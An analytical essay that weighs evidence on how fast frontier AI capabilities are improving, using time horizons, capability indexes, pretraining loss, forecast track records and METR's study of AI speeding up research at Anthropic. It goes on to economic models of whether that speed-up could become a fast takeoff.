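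According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, an eight-hour horizon describes how difficult a task is, not how long a model can work alone. Agents are usually several times faster than people at the tasks they complete. A model's chance of success also varies among tasks of the same length, so it isn't 50% on every task at the model's horizon. GPT-5 had a horizon of about 2 hours 17 minutes. On tasks of between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest.

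In March 2025 the best models had a horizon of about an hour, and horizons had doubled roughly every seven months since 2019. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026) repeated the estimate in January 2026 with 228 tasks, and the result depended on which models it included:

| Models included | Doubling time, original tasks | Doubling time, enlarged set |
|---|---|---|
| Released since 2019 | 196 days | 196 days |
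| Released since 2023 | 165 days | 131 days |
| Released since 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

Ten months later, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, put the doubling time at about 3.6 months. That is almost twice as fast as the original estimate of seven months, but no faster than METR had already found for models released since 2024. The best public models reached time horizons of up to 27 hours on new, harder tasks with checkable answers. At the original rate, horizons would have grown from one hour in March 2025 to only about seven hours by then. On coding and optimisation tasks, models also usually matched or beat the skilled people METR tested.

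They did much worse on tasks that need judgement. Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026) reports that METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. These weaknesses matter a great deal for claim 2, because an AI researcher has to decide which questions are worth studying and recognise a good answer. But the gap is narrowing. METR rated the newest models "borderline above the bar" at designing evaluations, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

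Going from 27 hours to a working month of 167 hours takes 2.6 doublings. Models would reach a month around September 2027 at one doubling every 3.6 months, or around June 2028 at one every seven months. Both dates are earlier than the range of late 2028 to early 2031 that Kwa and colleagues gave in 2025.

### How reliable the horizon figures are

The strongest models are the hardest to measure because they can do almost every task in the set. METR estimated a horizon of about 12 hours for Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 5.3 to 66 hours. With a doubling every 3.6 months, that interval covers 13 months of progress. Cotra (2026) notes in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* that only 19 of the software engineering tasks were longer than eight hours, and that Opus 4.6 solved 14 of them at least some of the time. With so few failures left,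 one or two more successes can change the estimate greatly. METR later warned that estimates above 16 hours were unreliable with that set of tasks.

The lengths of the longest tasks are uncertain. *Time Horizon 1.1* included 31 tasks of eight hours or more, but METR had timed people on only five of them and estimated the rest. Better measurements would be expensive, since having two experts attempt each of 50 forty-hour tasks would take 4,000 hours of skilled work.

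Errors in task length affect the horizons more than the trend. In *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed METR's data to allow for failed human attempts and for differences in how long people take. A systematic error as large as those differences could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short, but the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis. If all the horizons are wrong by the same factor, their growth rate stays the same and only the dates when they reach a given length shift. A factor of 2.3 shifts those dates by 1.2 doublings, or about four months at the current pace. The doubling time could still be wrong if METR gave its harder tasks to more skilled people, which ErnestScribbler didn't have the data to test.

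A doubling may also require more progress at some task lengths than at others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that AI models have almost as much trouble with two-minute tasks as with 30-minute ones. Extending the horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to five hours, although both are tenfold increases. Frontier models passed through the easy range between early 2023 and early 2025, which may have made progress look faster than it was. But that can't explain the pace since then. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 60 minutes on the enlarged set, and Claude Opus 4.5, released nine months later, had one of 320 minutes. That is a doubling every 3.7 months, all of it above the easy range.

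A more serious limitation is that a program has to be able to score the tasks. Real work is often messier. Kwa and colleagues rated their longer tasks on 16 kinds of messiness, such as limited resources or an environment that changes during the task. Models did worse on the messier tasks but improved at about the same rate, which is evidence against progress stalling only on messy work. But even the messiest of these tasks had automatic scoring. METR has since found that agents' results drop substantially when people judge the work as a whole.

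Horizons are also based on how long tasks take a newcomer. On a small set of METR's own software problems, outside contractors took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If that ratio holds more widely, a task that takes a newcomer 27 hours would take someone who already knows the project about 1.5 to 5.5 hours.

It is not clear what a much longer horizon would mean. In a note on the measure's limits, METR (2026) observed that all its tasks are self-contained, while most work that takes months requires collaboration. Cotra argues that larger projects are easier to divide. Several people can't usefully share the job of fixing one failing test, but a month-long project divides fairly well, and a project of several years is mostly a collection of shorter ones. If projects divided perfectly, AI agents that reliably handled 80-hour tasks could work on projects of any size, with some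 agents managing the others. Cotra doubts that this will fully work, because people on a project benefit from understanding the whole of it. But it might work for a surprisingly large class of software, in which case the horizon would understate what teams of agents can do.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

A benchmark stops being informative once the best models get nearly everything right. The research group Epoch AI gets round this with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score. *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, a set of notes on the method, explains that it uses item response theory, a technique from educational testing that estimates the ability of the test takers and the difficulty of the tests together. In simplified form:

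score = 1/(1 + e^(−a(C − D)))

*C* is the model's capability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty on the same scale, and *a* measures how sharply scores rise with capability. If a benchmark has a difficulty of 150 and *a* is 0.2 (an invented value), models with capabilities of 130, 140, 150, 160 and 170 would score 2%, 12%, 50%, 88% and 98%. Equal gains in capability therefore produce very unequal gains on the benchmark.

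A computer searches for the values of C, D and a that best fit all the known scores. The models don't all have to take the same benchmarks. If some models have taken both an easy benchmark and a hard one, their scores show how much harder the second is. We can then compare a model that took only the easy benchmark with a model that took only the hard one.

Epoch AI scores Claude 3.5 Sonnet, from June 2024, at 130 and GPT-5, from August 2025, at 150. It estimates that growth in the best score sped up by 90% in April 2024, around the time companies turned to reinforcement learning and reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering. In September 2026, it estimated that the best score had grown by about 14 points a year since September 2024. Claude Fable 5.2 set a record of 174 in November 2026, and GPT-6.2 Astra roughly tied it. A year earlier, the best model, Gemini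 3 Pro, had scored 154, so growth of 14 points a year would have led to about 168. Fable 5.2 was about five months ahead of that trend, but one record isn't enough to establish a faster one.

Epoch's index has risen in roughly a straight line since 2024 while time horizons have grown exponentially, but these can easily be two descriptions of the same progress. METR's curve has the same shape as Epoch's, but uses the logarithm of task length in place of difficulty, so a steady rise in capability appears as repeated doubling when converted into hours. *General capability* (Lewis, 2026) argues that no measure of AI capability has units of equal size, unlike the Celsius scale, where each degree is the same difference in temperature. On this argument, we can't tell from a chart whether AI in general is "improving exponentially" or "hitting the wall", because the answer depends on the scale. We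 can still use the charts to forecast particular achievements, such as when a model will complete a given task.

The 2024 speed-up may not have been general either. Epoch AI looked for it in separate measures, and the three that showed it mostly covered programming and mathematics. Programs can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, and AI companies had deliberately worked on them. The WeirdML V2 benchmark showed no clear speed-up, but its data from before reasoning models covered only about a year, too little to rule one out.

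The speed-up also came to different companies at different times. The pseudonymous writer nostalgebraist, in a late-2026 comment in *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, separates the index by company and finds that OpenAI's progress roughly doubled in speed in 2024, while Anthropic's did so only in late 2025. Anthropic's change has attracted more attention because METR's study inside the company attributed most of its continuing speed-up to AI assistance, as *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) reports. Nostalgebraist suggests that Anthropic may simply have expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did. If so, each company would have had one lasting jump in speed, and we should expect progress to continue at the new rate rather than keep accelerating.

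### Pretraining loss

AI companies rarely publish their pretraining loss, but OpenAI did so in November 2026 and Anthropic followed in December, both showing that loss falls over time. OpenAI tested 13 base models since GPT-3.5 on a fixed sample of its own code that it had kept out of their training. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra and Denain, 2026) fits two straight lines to OpenAI's results. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards, which is 7.1 times as fast.

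Ordinary scaling would not produce this sevenfold speedup, because its returns diminish. If effective compute had been growing threefold a year, it would have to grow by at least 3 to the seventh power, or about 2,200-fold, a year to make loss fall seven times as fast. No company can buy chips that quickly, so OpenAI must have found much better methods, released gains that had built up earlier, or changed its training data. More code in the training data, for example, would lower the loss on OpenAI's code more than it improved the model in general.

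In *gw's Shortform*, the pseudonymous writer gw (2026) favours the explanation that a backlog of gains had built up. By this account, OpenAI failed to scale up pretraining for about two years, and could then quickly use the computing power it had acquired in the meantime. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described a model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. If this explanation is right, the steep fall should end when the backlog is used up. Thirteen models are too few to rule that out, especially since Cotra and Denain had to estimate two slopes and the date of the change from the same points.

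But a test by other researchers suggests OpenAI's models did improve unusually fast. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* measures how long a task a model can do without writing out its reasoning, which should depend heavily on the quality of the base model. The researchers had used data up to April 2026 to predict a horizon of about 7 minutes by 2028 and 30 minutes by the end of the decade. GPT-6 Astra's horizon was probably already 15 to 40 minutes in 2026, although it did so well on the tasks that the true figure could be anywhere from 8 minutes to an hour.

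Loss doesn't capture the gains from reinforcement learning, so a model with lower loss isn't always more capable, as OpenAI's GPT-4.5 and o3 show. GPT-4.5, released in February 2025, came from an exceptionally large training run. A year later, Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026) estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions*, with wide uncertainty, that no leading company had yet done a substantially larger one. We should therefore expect GPT-4.5 to have a very low loss for its time, yet it scored only 137 on Epoch's index. Seven weeks later, OpenAI released o3, which relied much more on reinforcement learning and scored 147. At 14 points a year, the 10-point gap equals about eight months of progress.

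In 2026, OpenAI's loss fell much faster, but capability indexes stayed close to their earlier trends. *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026), from the Swedish site Techkoll, describes a possible explanation that METR published on 5 December. It is that models differ in how well they use additional output, such as longer written reasoning, so their scores can improve by less than their loss would suggest. METR presents this as a hypothesis and says it reviewed the note less thoroughly than its usual reports.

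Falling loss also doesn't prove that more computing power caused it. Kaplan writes that algorithmic progress has driven most of the recent growth in capabilities, and that Anthropic trained most of the Claude models it released in 2026 with fewer than 10^26 operations. A shortage of chips might therefore slow progress less than the word "scaling" suggests, although researchers also need computing power to test new algorithms.

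### Exponential growth or an S-curve

Many technologies follow an S-curve, which looks exponential at first and levels off as it approaches a ceiling. METR doesn't fit an S-curve to its time horizons because it has seen no slowdown, and without one, tiny differences in the data would lead to very different estimates of the ceiling.

Suppose today's horizon is 1 and the ceiling is K. After enough time for n doublings, exponential growth reaches 2^n, while the standard S-curve, known as the logistic curve, reaches:

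2^n × K/(2^n + K − 1)

If the ceiling is 100 times today's level, the two paths compare like this:

| Doublings | Time at 3.6 months each | Exponential | S-curve | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7 months | 4 | 3.9 | 3% |
| 5 | 18 months | 32 | 24 | 24% |
| 7 | 25 months | 128 | 56 | 56% |
| 10 | 36 months | 1,024 | 91 | 91% |

Nobody could detect a 3% shortfall when a single model's horizon is uncertain by a factor of two or more. A 24% shortfall would still be hard to see in individual models, but a fit to many models might detect the slowdown, because the S-curve's doubling time would by then have lengthened from 3.6 months to 4.8. The difference would be obvious after seven doublings, but by then models on the S-curve, starting from 27 hours, would be completing tasks that take a person about nine months. So even if progress eventually levels off, AI could have that ability in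 about two years.

A low ceiling would become visible much sooner. If the limit were ten times today's level, the shortfall would be 23% after two doublings and 76% after five. Continued growth is therefore some evidence against a nearby limit. Anyone who thought in March 2025 that horizons would level off below ten hours was wrong.

Growth could also be faster than exponential. In a note on the measure's limits, METR accepts that AGI would arguably have an infinite time horizon, and that doubling times must therefore eventually shrink, but says there is little data on how quickly this would happen. If each doubling took 10% less time than the last, the next five would take 15 months instead of 18, again a small difference, but the horizon would become infinite after 36 months. If each took 5% less, the next five would take 16 months and the horizon would become infinite after 72.

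Since the data fit all these curves for now, forecasters have to rely on arguments about causes. An essay from early 2026, *METR Time Horizons*, predicted that horizons would probably go back to doubling every seven months in 2026 or 2027. Companies had been expanding reinforcement learning quickly from a small base, and they could not keep up that pace once it used a sizeable share of their computing power. The essay also predicted that growth in computing power would slow after 2030, when sustaining it would cost trillions of dollars. By November 2026 the first of these slowdowns had not appeared in METR's estimates, but the prediction also covers 2027, and its reasoning remains plausible.

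### How earlier forecasts fared

Since early 2025, forecasters have underestimated AI progress more often than they have overestimated it. Todd (2026), in *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, compared 18 months of predictions with what happened. Superforecasters, who have the best records at predicting world events, underestimated progress the most, along with the general public. AI experts underestimated it by less. Company leaders were the main group to overestimate it, and events they expected within six months tended to take six to 18 months.

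Some of the predictions Todd examined were his own:

| Measure | Forecast | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| FrontierMath, a hard mathematics benchmark | Todd: 32% by the end of 2026 | 40% by the end of 2025, 94% by September 2026 |
| LiveCodeBench Pro, a programming benchmark | Todd: 23% by the end of 2026 | 53% by the end of 2025 |
| Time horizon at 80% success | Most forecasters: 3 hours by the end of 2026 | 3 hours in April 2026 |
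| Combined annual revenue rate of OpenAI and Anthropic | Superforecasters: $90 billion by the end of 2026 | $100 billion by July 2026 |

The largest error was in mathematics. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a problem as hard as the Millennium Prize problems, a famous set of open questions, in about 2054. Todd reports that AI seems to have solved one in September 2026, although formal validation could take several years. Todd had given this a 7% chance of happening by the end of 2027.

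These misses are not independent. Todd explains that in early 2025 nobody knew whether the faster trend that began in 2024 would last, and that he often placed his forecasts halfway between the old trend and the new one. The faster trend continued, so every forecast that allowed for a return to the old pace was too low. The misses are roughly one mistake about the trend, repeated across many benchmarks, so they are weaker evidence of a general bias than the same number of independent misses would be.

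In January 2026, Cotra predicted a time horizon of 24 hours by the end of the year, with an 80% chance that it would be below about 40 hours. Opus 4.6 reached an estimated 12 hours only weeks later. By March she thought her forecast was much too conservative and guessed that the horizon would exceed 100 hours by the end of the year. METR's figure in November was 27 hours, very close to her original prediction, though the comparison isn't exact because METR had by then switched to harder tasks. She still seems to have overreacted to one noisy measurement, since the estimate for Opus 4.6 had an interval of 5.3 to 66 hours.

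The best-known forecast to err on the fast side is *AI 2027*, a scenario from the AI Futures Project that describes AI automating its own research during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo, who co-wrote it, graded its predictions for 2025 and found that measurable progress had run at about 65% of the predicted pace. They raised this to about 75% in July 2026 as more data came in. Scores on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software bugs, fell especially far short. The scenario had them rising from 72% to 85% by mid-2025, but the best actual score was 74.5%. OpenAI's revenue, though, slightly exceeded the prediction. At 75% of the predicted pace, something the scenario places two years ahead would take two years and eight months, which is a fairly small error for such an aggressive forecast.

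Forecasters who badly underestimated AI's benchmark performance were often right about how little it would change economic output. Most forecasters, including Todd, expected no large effects on GDP or employment by late 2026, and none had appeared. The gap between benchmark results and economic effects may be partly a delay while companies learn to use the technology, but it probably also reflects that benchmarks are easier than jobs. OpenAI has reported that its models do less well on real tasks from its employees than on METR's original tasks.

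## Whether faster progress leads to a fast takeoff

Rising capabilities are compatible with both a fast takeoff and decades of steady improvement. Which one happens depends on claim 3, that automated research speeds up AI progress, and claim 4, that the speed-up then reinforces itself and outpaces society's response. In November 2026, METR published substantial evidence for claim 3 from inside Anthropic. The evidence for claim 4 is weaker, and most of it comes from economic models.

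### When progress feeds itself

Economists usually assume that research gets harder as a field advances. A simple version of their model uses A for the level of AI software, meaning how much a company can do with a given amount of computing power. S is research input, the effective amount of work that goes into improving the software:

growth rate of A = k × S^λ × A^(−β)

Here k is a constant, and λ measures how much extra research helps. At λ = 1, doubling S doubles the growth rate, while at lower values researchers partly duplicate one another's work. β measures how quickly new ideas get harder to find. At β = 0.5, each doubling of A lowers the growth rate by 29% unless research input rises to compensate. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) gives two examples of easy gains that can be made only once: removing duplicated text from training data, and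 correcting the balance between model size and data, as Hoffmann and colleagues did with Chinchilla.

While people do the research, S grows only as fast as companies add staff and equipment. If AI does the research on a fixed stock of chips, software that is twice as efficient can run twice as many AI researchers, so S rises in proportion to A. Substituting A for S makes the growth rate proportional to A^(λ−β), so growth accelerates if λ/β exceeds 1. This ratio is the number of times software doubles when total research effort doubles. When it is above 1, each round of research produces more than enough new AI researchers to make up for the remaining problems being harder.

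The table shows what different ratios would mean if β is 0.5 and the first doubling of software takes six months. Both values are invented.

| λ/β | First 5 doublings | First 10 doublings | Time until progress is 3 times as fast |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 35 months | 84 months | Never |
| 1 | 30 months | 60 months | Never |
| 1.2 | 26 months | 45 months | 60 months |
| 2 | 17 months | 20 months | 14 months |

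A ratio of 1.2 satisfies the condition for runaway growth, but progress would still take five years to triple in speed. That would give governments far more time than a ratio of 2 would. So a ratio above 1 isn't enough to show that a fast takeoff is coming.

A fast takeoff is also possible with a ratio below 1 if automation increases research input enough. Suppose the ratio is 0.8 and a company suddenly gets a hundred times as much research input. Software would then double in just under a month. Each later doubling would take 7% longer than the last, but the first year would contain about nine doublings, or more than four years of progress at the old pace.

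### Whether computing power holds research back

AI researchers also need computing power to test their ideas. If labour and experiment compute matter equally, we can write S as the square root of labour times the square root of compute. With compute fixed, doubling labour raises S by only 41%. The growth rate is then proportional to A^(λ/2−β), so progress accelerates only if λ/β exceeds 2.

That square-root rule is a case of what economists call a Cobb–Douglas function. It assumes that better or faster researchers can partly make up for a shortage of compute, for example by designing experiments more carefully. How far they can do so is the elasticity of substitution, which is 1 in the Cobb–Douglas case. The next table gives labour and compute equal weight and shows how much research input rises when only labour increases:

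| Increase in labour | Perfect substitutes | Cobb–Douglas | Poor substitutes (elasticity 0.5) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1.5 times | 1.4 times | 1.3 times |
| 10 times | 5.5 times | 3.2 times | 1.8 times |
| 100 times | 50.5 times | 10 times | 1.98 times |
| Unlimited | Unlimited | Unlimited | 2 times |

In the last column, even infinitely many AI researchers would only double research input. Progress would speed up for a while, then slow down again as ideas got harder to find. It would avoid this slowdown only if ideas got *easier* to find as software improved. Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, consider that fairly implausible, because human researchers alone could then have set off an intelligence explosion.

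They estimated the elasticity from the spending of OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024. Compute became much cheaper relative to staff over those years, so changes in how companies combined the two should show how easily one replaces the other. Measuring research compute in raw operations gives an elasticity of 2.58, which makes a software explosion plausible. Measuring it by the number of experiments a company could run at close to the size of its largest models gives −0.10. The theory doesn't allow negative values, but this estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and an elasticity of zero would mean that labour can't replace experiments at all.

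Neither result deserves much confidence. The data consist of 27 yearly observations, and Whitfill and Wu had no figures for how much compute most of the companies used for research. They assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on one news report about OpenAI in 2024. They point out that this assumption could make the second result badly wrong, because it implies that the number of large experiments never changed.

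The two versions show that people disagree about whether researchers can learn enough from small experiments. Forethought argues that better algorithms have historically made experiments more efficient, so the same chips could run more and more of them. That reply works if discoveries made on small models carry over to large ones. But if researchers have to test ideas at nearly full size, better algorithms won't let them run more experiments, because the same algorithms make the frontier model more powerful, and testing near its scale takes as much hardware as before.

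Forethought discusses training time as a similar obstacle. Each new generation of models can take months to train, but more efficient algorithms could also shorten training. In August 2026, the AI Futures Project added training time to its own takeoff model. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) report in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that this made very fast takeoffs less likely in the model.

### Estimates of the feedback

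The historical evidence doesn't settle whether λ/β is above or below 1. According to Whitfill and Wu, a 2024 analysis by Ege Erdil and colleagues at Epoch AI found that a ratio above 1 was possible, but that the evidence was imperfect and differed between fields.

Tadepalli splits the feedback into two parts, both of which must be strong enough. Efficiency is how much research AI does per unit of compute on tasks it can already handle. Capability is the share of research tasks it can handle. If only efficiency improves, the tasks that still need humans eventually limit the pace of research, while improving capability alone means the company has to spread the same chips over more tasks.

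For each part, he estimates a return, which works like λ/β and has to exceed 1. The estimate is 3.45 for capability, which he derives from METR's time horizons (95% interval 0.60 to 8.22), but only 1.07 for efficiency (0.45 to 2.52). When he drew the inputs at random from their plausible ranges, 49% of the draws led to an explosion. Better data on efficiency would help the most. Of the draws with the fastest fifth of efficiency progress, 85% led to an explosion, compared with none of those with the slowest fifth, and published estimates of that progress differ by a factor of ten.

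The 49% is probably too high if experiments are a serious constraint, because Tadepalli's model leaves out the compute they use. Giving experiments the same weight as labour would roughly halve the return on efficiency, to about 0.5. The condition would then hold only near the top of his range.

In *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) calculate that progress sustains its own acceleration if each additional point on the Epoch Capabilities Index makes AI research at least 15% more productive. They estimate from engineers' reports that the gain has been around 9% per point since companies introduced coding agents. At 14 points a year, gains of 9% compound to a 3.3-fold rise in productivity each year, and gains of 15% to a 7-fold rise.

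Cunningham and colleagues therefore think the feedback is not yet strong enough to sustain itself, although it seems to be strengthening. Their test holds human labour and training compute fixed, but both are growing, so progress could keep accelerating for some time even if the feedback fails the test. They also distinguish narrow abilities, such as optimising AI code, from broad abilities useful in the rest of the economy. A feedback loop confined to narrow abilities might greatly raise AI companies' benchmark scores while changing the rest of the economy much less.

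### METR's study of Anthropic

METR's investigation gives more direct evidence on claim 3. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that METR staff, equivalent to about two and a half full-time people, worked at Anthropic for 11 weeks, from 12 August to 29 October 2026. They held about 15 interviews and examined benchmark scores, training compute, headcount and AI use. Anthropic gave METR free use of its models but no payment.

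METR compared the growth of Anthropic's version of the capability index (AECI) since October 2025 with its growth from March 2024 until then:

| Analysis | Growth compared with the earlier rate |
|---|---|
| Main estimate | 1.9 times (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8) |
| Range across other ways of analysing the data | 1.1 to 2.9 times |
| Models from all developers included | 1.4 times |

METR judges that Anthropic is improving its models about twice as fast as before on well-specified tasks, though it would not be surprised by a factor near 1.3 or 3. By that main estimate, Anthropic made almost two years of progress in one year. That is a large acceleration but not a fast takeoff, which would require several years of progress in one year.

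METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration in AI progress. It guesses that AI accounts for perhaps 80% of the current acceleration, but that other factors probably contributed when the acceleration began in late 2025. AI still can't make highly significant contributions to the most important parts of model training entirely by itself, but researchers at Anthropic described "signs of life" suggesting that it soon might.

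The finding most relevant to claim 4 is that METR saw no obvious bottleneck that would prevent further acceleration over the next year, as Lorica (2026) notes in *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*. But Anthropic redacted METR's analysis of the bottlenecks, along with most of the other evidence METR found most informative. Outsiders can therefore examine the index in some detail, but they have to trust METR on what caused the acceleration and whether it will continue.

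There are some reasons to be cautious about that trust. Midway through, Anthropic dropped a planned check of how it divided its compute between safety and capabilities. One member of METR's team received and declined a job offer from Anthropic during the period, though a colleague without that conflict reviewed the person's work. METR also acknowledged that it could lose access to companies in future if it criticised redactions. It is reassuring that METR disclosed all of this itself, but the disclosure doesn't make up for the missing data.

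### Other explanations for the doubling

The index alone doesn't establish that AI caused the acceleration. The pseudonymous writer dprkay (*dprkay's Shortform*, 2026) redraws METR's chart and finds that a sudden jump with Claude Mythos, followed by growth at 1.63 times the earlier rate, also fits well. A larger or better-trained model could produce such a jump without AI speeding up AI research. Mowshowitz (*AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, 2026) replies that a jump alone can explain the scores of the public models but not those of the unreleased ones, which kept rising faster afterwards. METR also rejected a jump alone as the explanation.

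However, the unreleased models may add less information than their number suggests. Two of them have the same dates as public models, which dprkay takes to mean that they are versions of the same underlying systems, in which case we shouldn't count them as independent evidence. Even 1.63 times the earlier rate would be a substantial acceleration, so this explanation weakens METR's estimate, but the remaining acceleration would still need a cause.

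The rival explanation from nostalgebraist, that Anthropic expanded reinforcement learning later than OpenAI did, is harder to rule out. OpenAI's similar speed-up came in 2024, when coding agents were too weak to be a plausible cause, so a doubling can evidently happen without much help from AI. If a doubling at Anthropic had a 60% chance of happening with AI greatly speeding up research, and a 30% chance without that, the likelihood ratio would be only 2. METR's private evidence may well make the true ratio much higher, but readers outside METR and Anthropic can't tell how much higher.

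Including other developers' models also lowers the estimate, from 1.9 to 1.4. METR says this may be because Anthropic's earlier scores were too low, or because its models are less closely tuned to benchmarks than its competitors' models. If the earlier scores were too low, some of the acceleration is an artefact, because Anthropic started from a higher level than the index showed.

### From doubled progress to a tenfold speed-up

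If AI has doubled the pace of Anthropic's overall progress, it must have made the company's researchers more than twice as fast. Cotra estimates this speedup in three steps and arrives at a factor of about ten.

1. Effective compute grows through better algorithms and through more training compute. AI has sped up only the algorithms, so they must be improving more than twice as fast to double the total. Cotra puts this at about 2.5 to 3 times, and widens the range to 2 to 3 because the size and cause of the acceleration are uncertain.
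2. Researchers also need compute for experiments. If the two inputs matter equally, the speed-up in labour has to be the square of the speed-up in algorithms, or about 4 to 9 times.
3. Faster progress uses up the easy ideas sooner. Keeping up the new pace after several months takes still more labour, which brings the estimate to about 10 times.

She describes this as a time warp in which every researcher lives through ten days for each day outside. Hiring ten times as many people would achieve much less, because they would duplicate work and spend time coordinating.

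The first step depends on how much of the earlier progress came from algorithms. If their share was a, and AI has made overall progress m times as fast, then algorithmic progress has to be 1 + (m − 1)/a times as fast. The next table varies both figures and shows the researcher speed-up before allowing for harder ideas:

| Overall speed-up due to AI | Share of earlier progress from algorithms | Algorithmic speed-up | Researcher speed-up if compute matters equally | Researcher speed-up if labour and compute are perfect substitutes |
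|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 times | 1/2 | 3 times | 9 times | 5 times |
| 2 times | 2/3 | 2.5 times | 6.3 times | 4 times |
| 1.7 times | 2/3 | 2.1 times | 4.2 times | 3.1 times |
| 1.7 times | 4/5 | 1.9 times | 3.5 times | 2.8 times |
| 1.3 times | 4/5 | 1.4 times | 1.9 times | 1.8 times |

Crediting AI with 80% of METR's main estimate gives an overall speed-up of about 1.7, and applying the same 80% to the estimate for all developers gives 1.3. Kaplan's statement that algorithms have dominated recent progress supports setting their share of progress at four-fifths rather than one-half. With that share, the researcher speed-up is about 2 to 3.5 times, well below Cotra's 4 to 9.

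Ideas becoming harder to find can close much of that gap. If λ/β is 1 and labour and compute matter equally, an extra half-doubling of software doubles the labour needed to sustain a given pace. A company whose software used to double every six months, and now doubles every three, would gain that extra half-doubling in three months. The 3.5 in the table would then become 7, and the 4.2 would become more than 8. Ten is therefore a reasonable figure if AI caused most of a true doubling, but the figure could easily be half that, or less if METR's lower estimates are right.

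Cotra's calculation also bears on the dispute over compute. If labour and compute were poor substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, speeding up researchers could at most double research input, so AI could hardly have made algorithms improve 2.5 times as fast. If METR is right about both the acceleration and its cause, its finding is therefore evidence against a tight compute bottleneck, at least at today's level of automation. The bottleneck could still appear later, when there are many more AI researchers relative to the chips available for experiments.

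### What staff reports and code counts are worth

Cotra notes that her tenfold estimate is close to what Anthropic's staff informally report, a speedup of about 12 times from the company's internal models. But people are poor judges of how much AI speeds them up. *We are Changing our Developer Productivity Experiment Design* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2026) describes METR's earlier trial, in which AI tools slowed experienced programmers down by 20%, though the programmers thought the tools had sped them up by about 20%.

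Formal surveys can have problems too. METR (2026) reviewed Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that a staff survey cited in it provided little evidence about overall risk, partly because of the survey's sample size, coarse questions and framing. In a later Anthropic survey, from spring 2026, the typical reported speed-up was fourfold. Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* argues that if this figure were right, Anthropic would have to be indifferent between having AI and having every technical employee do everything four times as fast without it, including meetings and thinking. The post describes that as very unlikely.

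Code output is a better starting point. In *When AI builds itself*, Anthropic says that each engineer contributed eight times as much code per day in the second quarter of 2026 as before AI tools, though it calls this almost certainly an overstatement of the productivity gain. To work out what the figure implies, Kwa (2026) assumes that researchers used to spend half their time coding and that AI helps only with coding. Under the Cobb–Douglas rule, eight times the code then makes a researcher the square root of 8, or about 2.8, times as productive.

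The overall gain stays close to 2.8 whether code is a better or worse substitute for other work. If it is a poor substitute, researchers soon have all the code they can use and move on to other tasks, so they would produce eight times as much code only if AI made coding enormously faster. If it is a good substitute, they produce that much by spending most of their day on code.

The quality of the code matters more. Programmers in METR's trial wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines per task when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is now 1.83 times as long for the same task, and AI speeds up important code less than trivial code, the gain falls to about 2 times. Some of the new code may also be barely useful, such as a tool for drawing a project's dependencies that nobody would have written by hand. Kwa's final estimate is roughly 2.5 times.

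Kwa's estimate of 2.5 times is for April to June, and AI has improved since then. In August, Lifland and colleagues estimated from staff surveys that the gain from AI (the speed-up minus one) was doubling about every 3.6 months, while Kokotajlo estimated five months. Applying those rates to Kwa's figure gives roughly 4 to 5 times by the end of October. This crude extrapolation is closer to the middle of the table than to the staff's 12. It is still a very large change, given that AI's measured effect on experienced programmers was negative in early 2025.

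### How the AI Futures Project changed its forecast

METR's report surprised forecasters who already expected fast progress. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, had expected a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times in 2026, according to Mowshowitz. The AI Futures Project had published new forecasts less than three months before the report. Even the most aggressive of these, Kokotajlo's, gave less than a 4% chance that AI would be speeding up progress by at least 1.7 times in November.

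In August, the group had also estimated that events were moving at 70% to 90% of the pace in its *AI 2027* scenario. It now calculated that AI's contribution to progress was five months ahead of the scenario. In *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026), all the forecasters predict that a "superhuman AI researcher" will probably arrive in 2027 unless companies deliberately slow down. They define this roughly as AI that a company would give up all its human researchers to keep, even if it could hire the best people in the world. They give a 35% to 65% chance that AI able to automate all white-collar work will exist before 2028.

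They used several methods to date the superhuman AI researcher:

| Method | Predicted date |
|---|---|
| Extend recent gains in AI's research judgement along a straight line | July to September 2027 |
| Extend the share of Anthropic's research tasks that AI has automated | Late 2027 |
| Extend the speed-ups that staff report | Mid-2028 |
| Keep only the runs of the full model that match a 1.7-fold speed-up in November 2026 | February 2027 |

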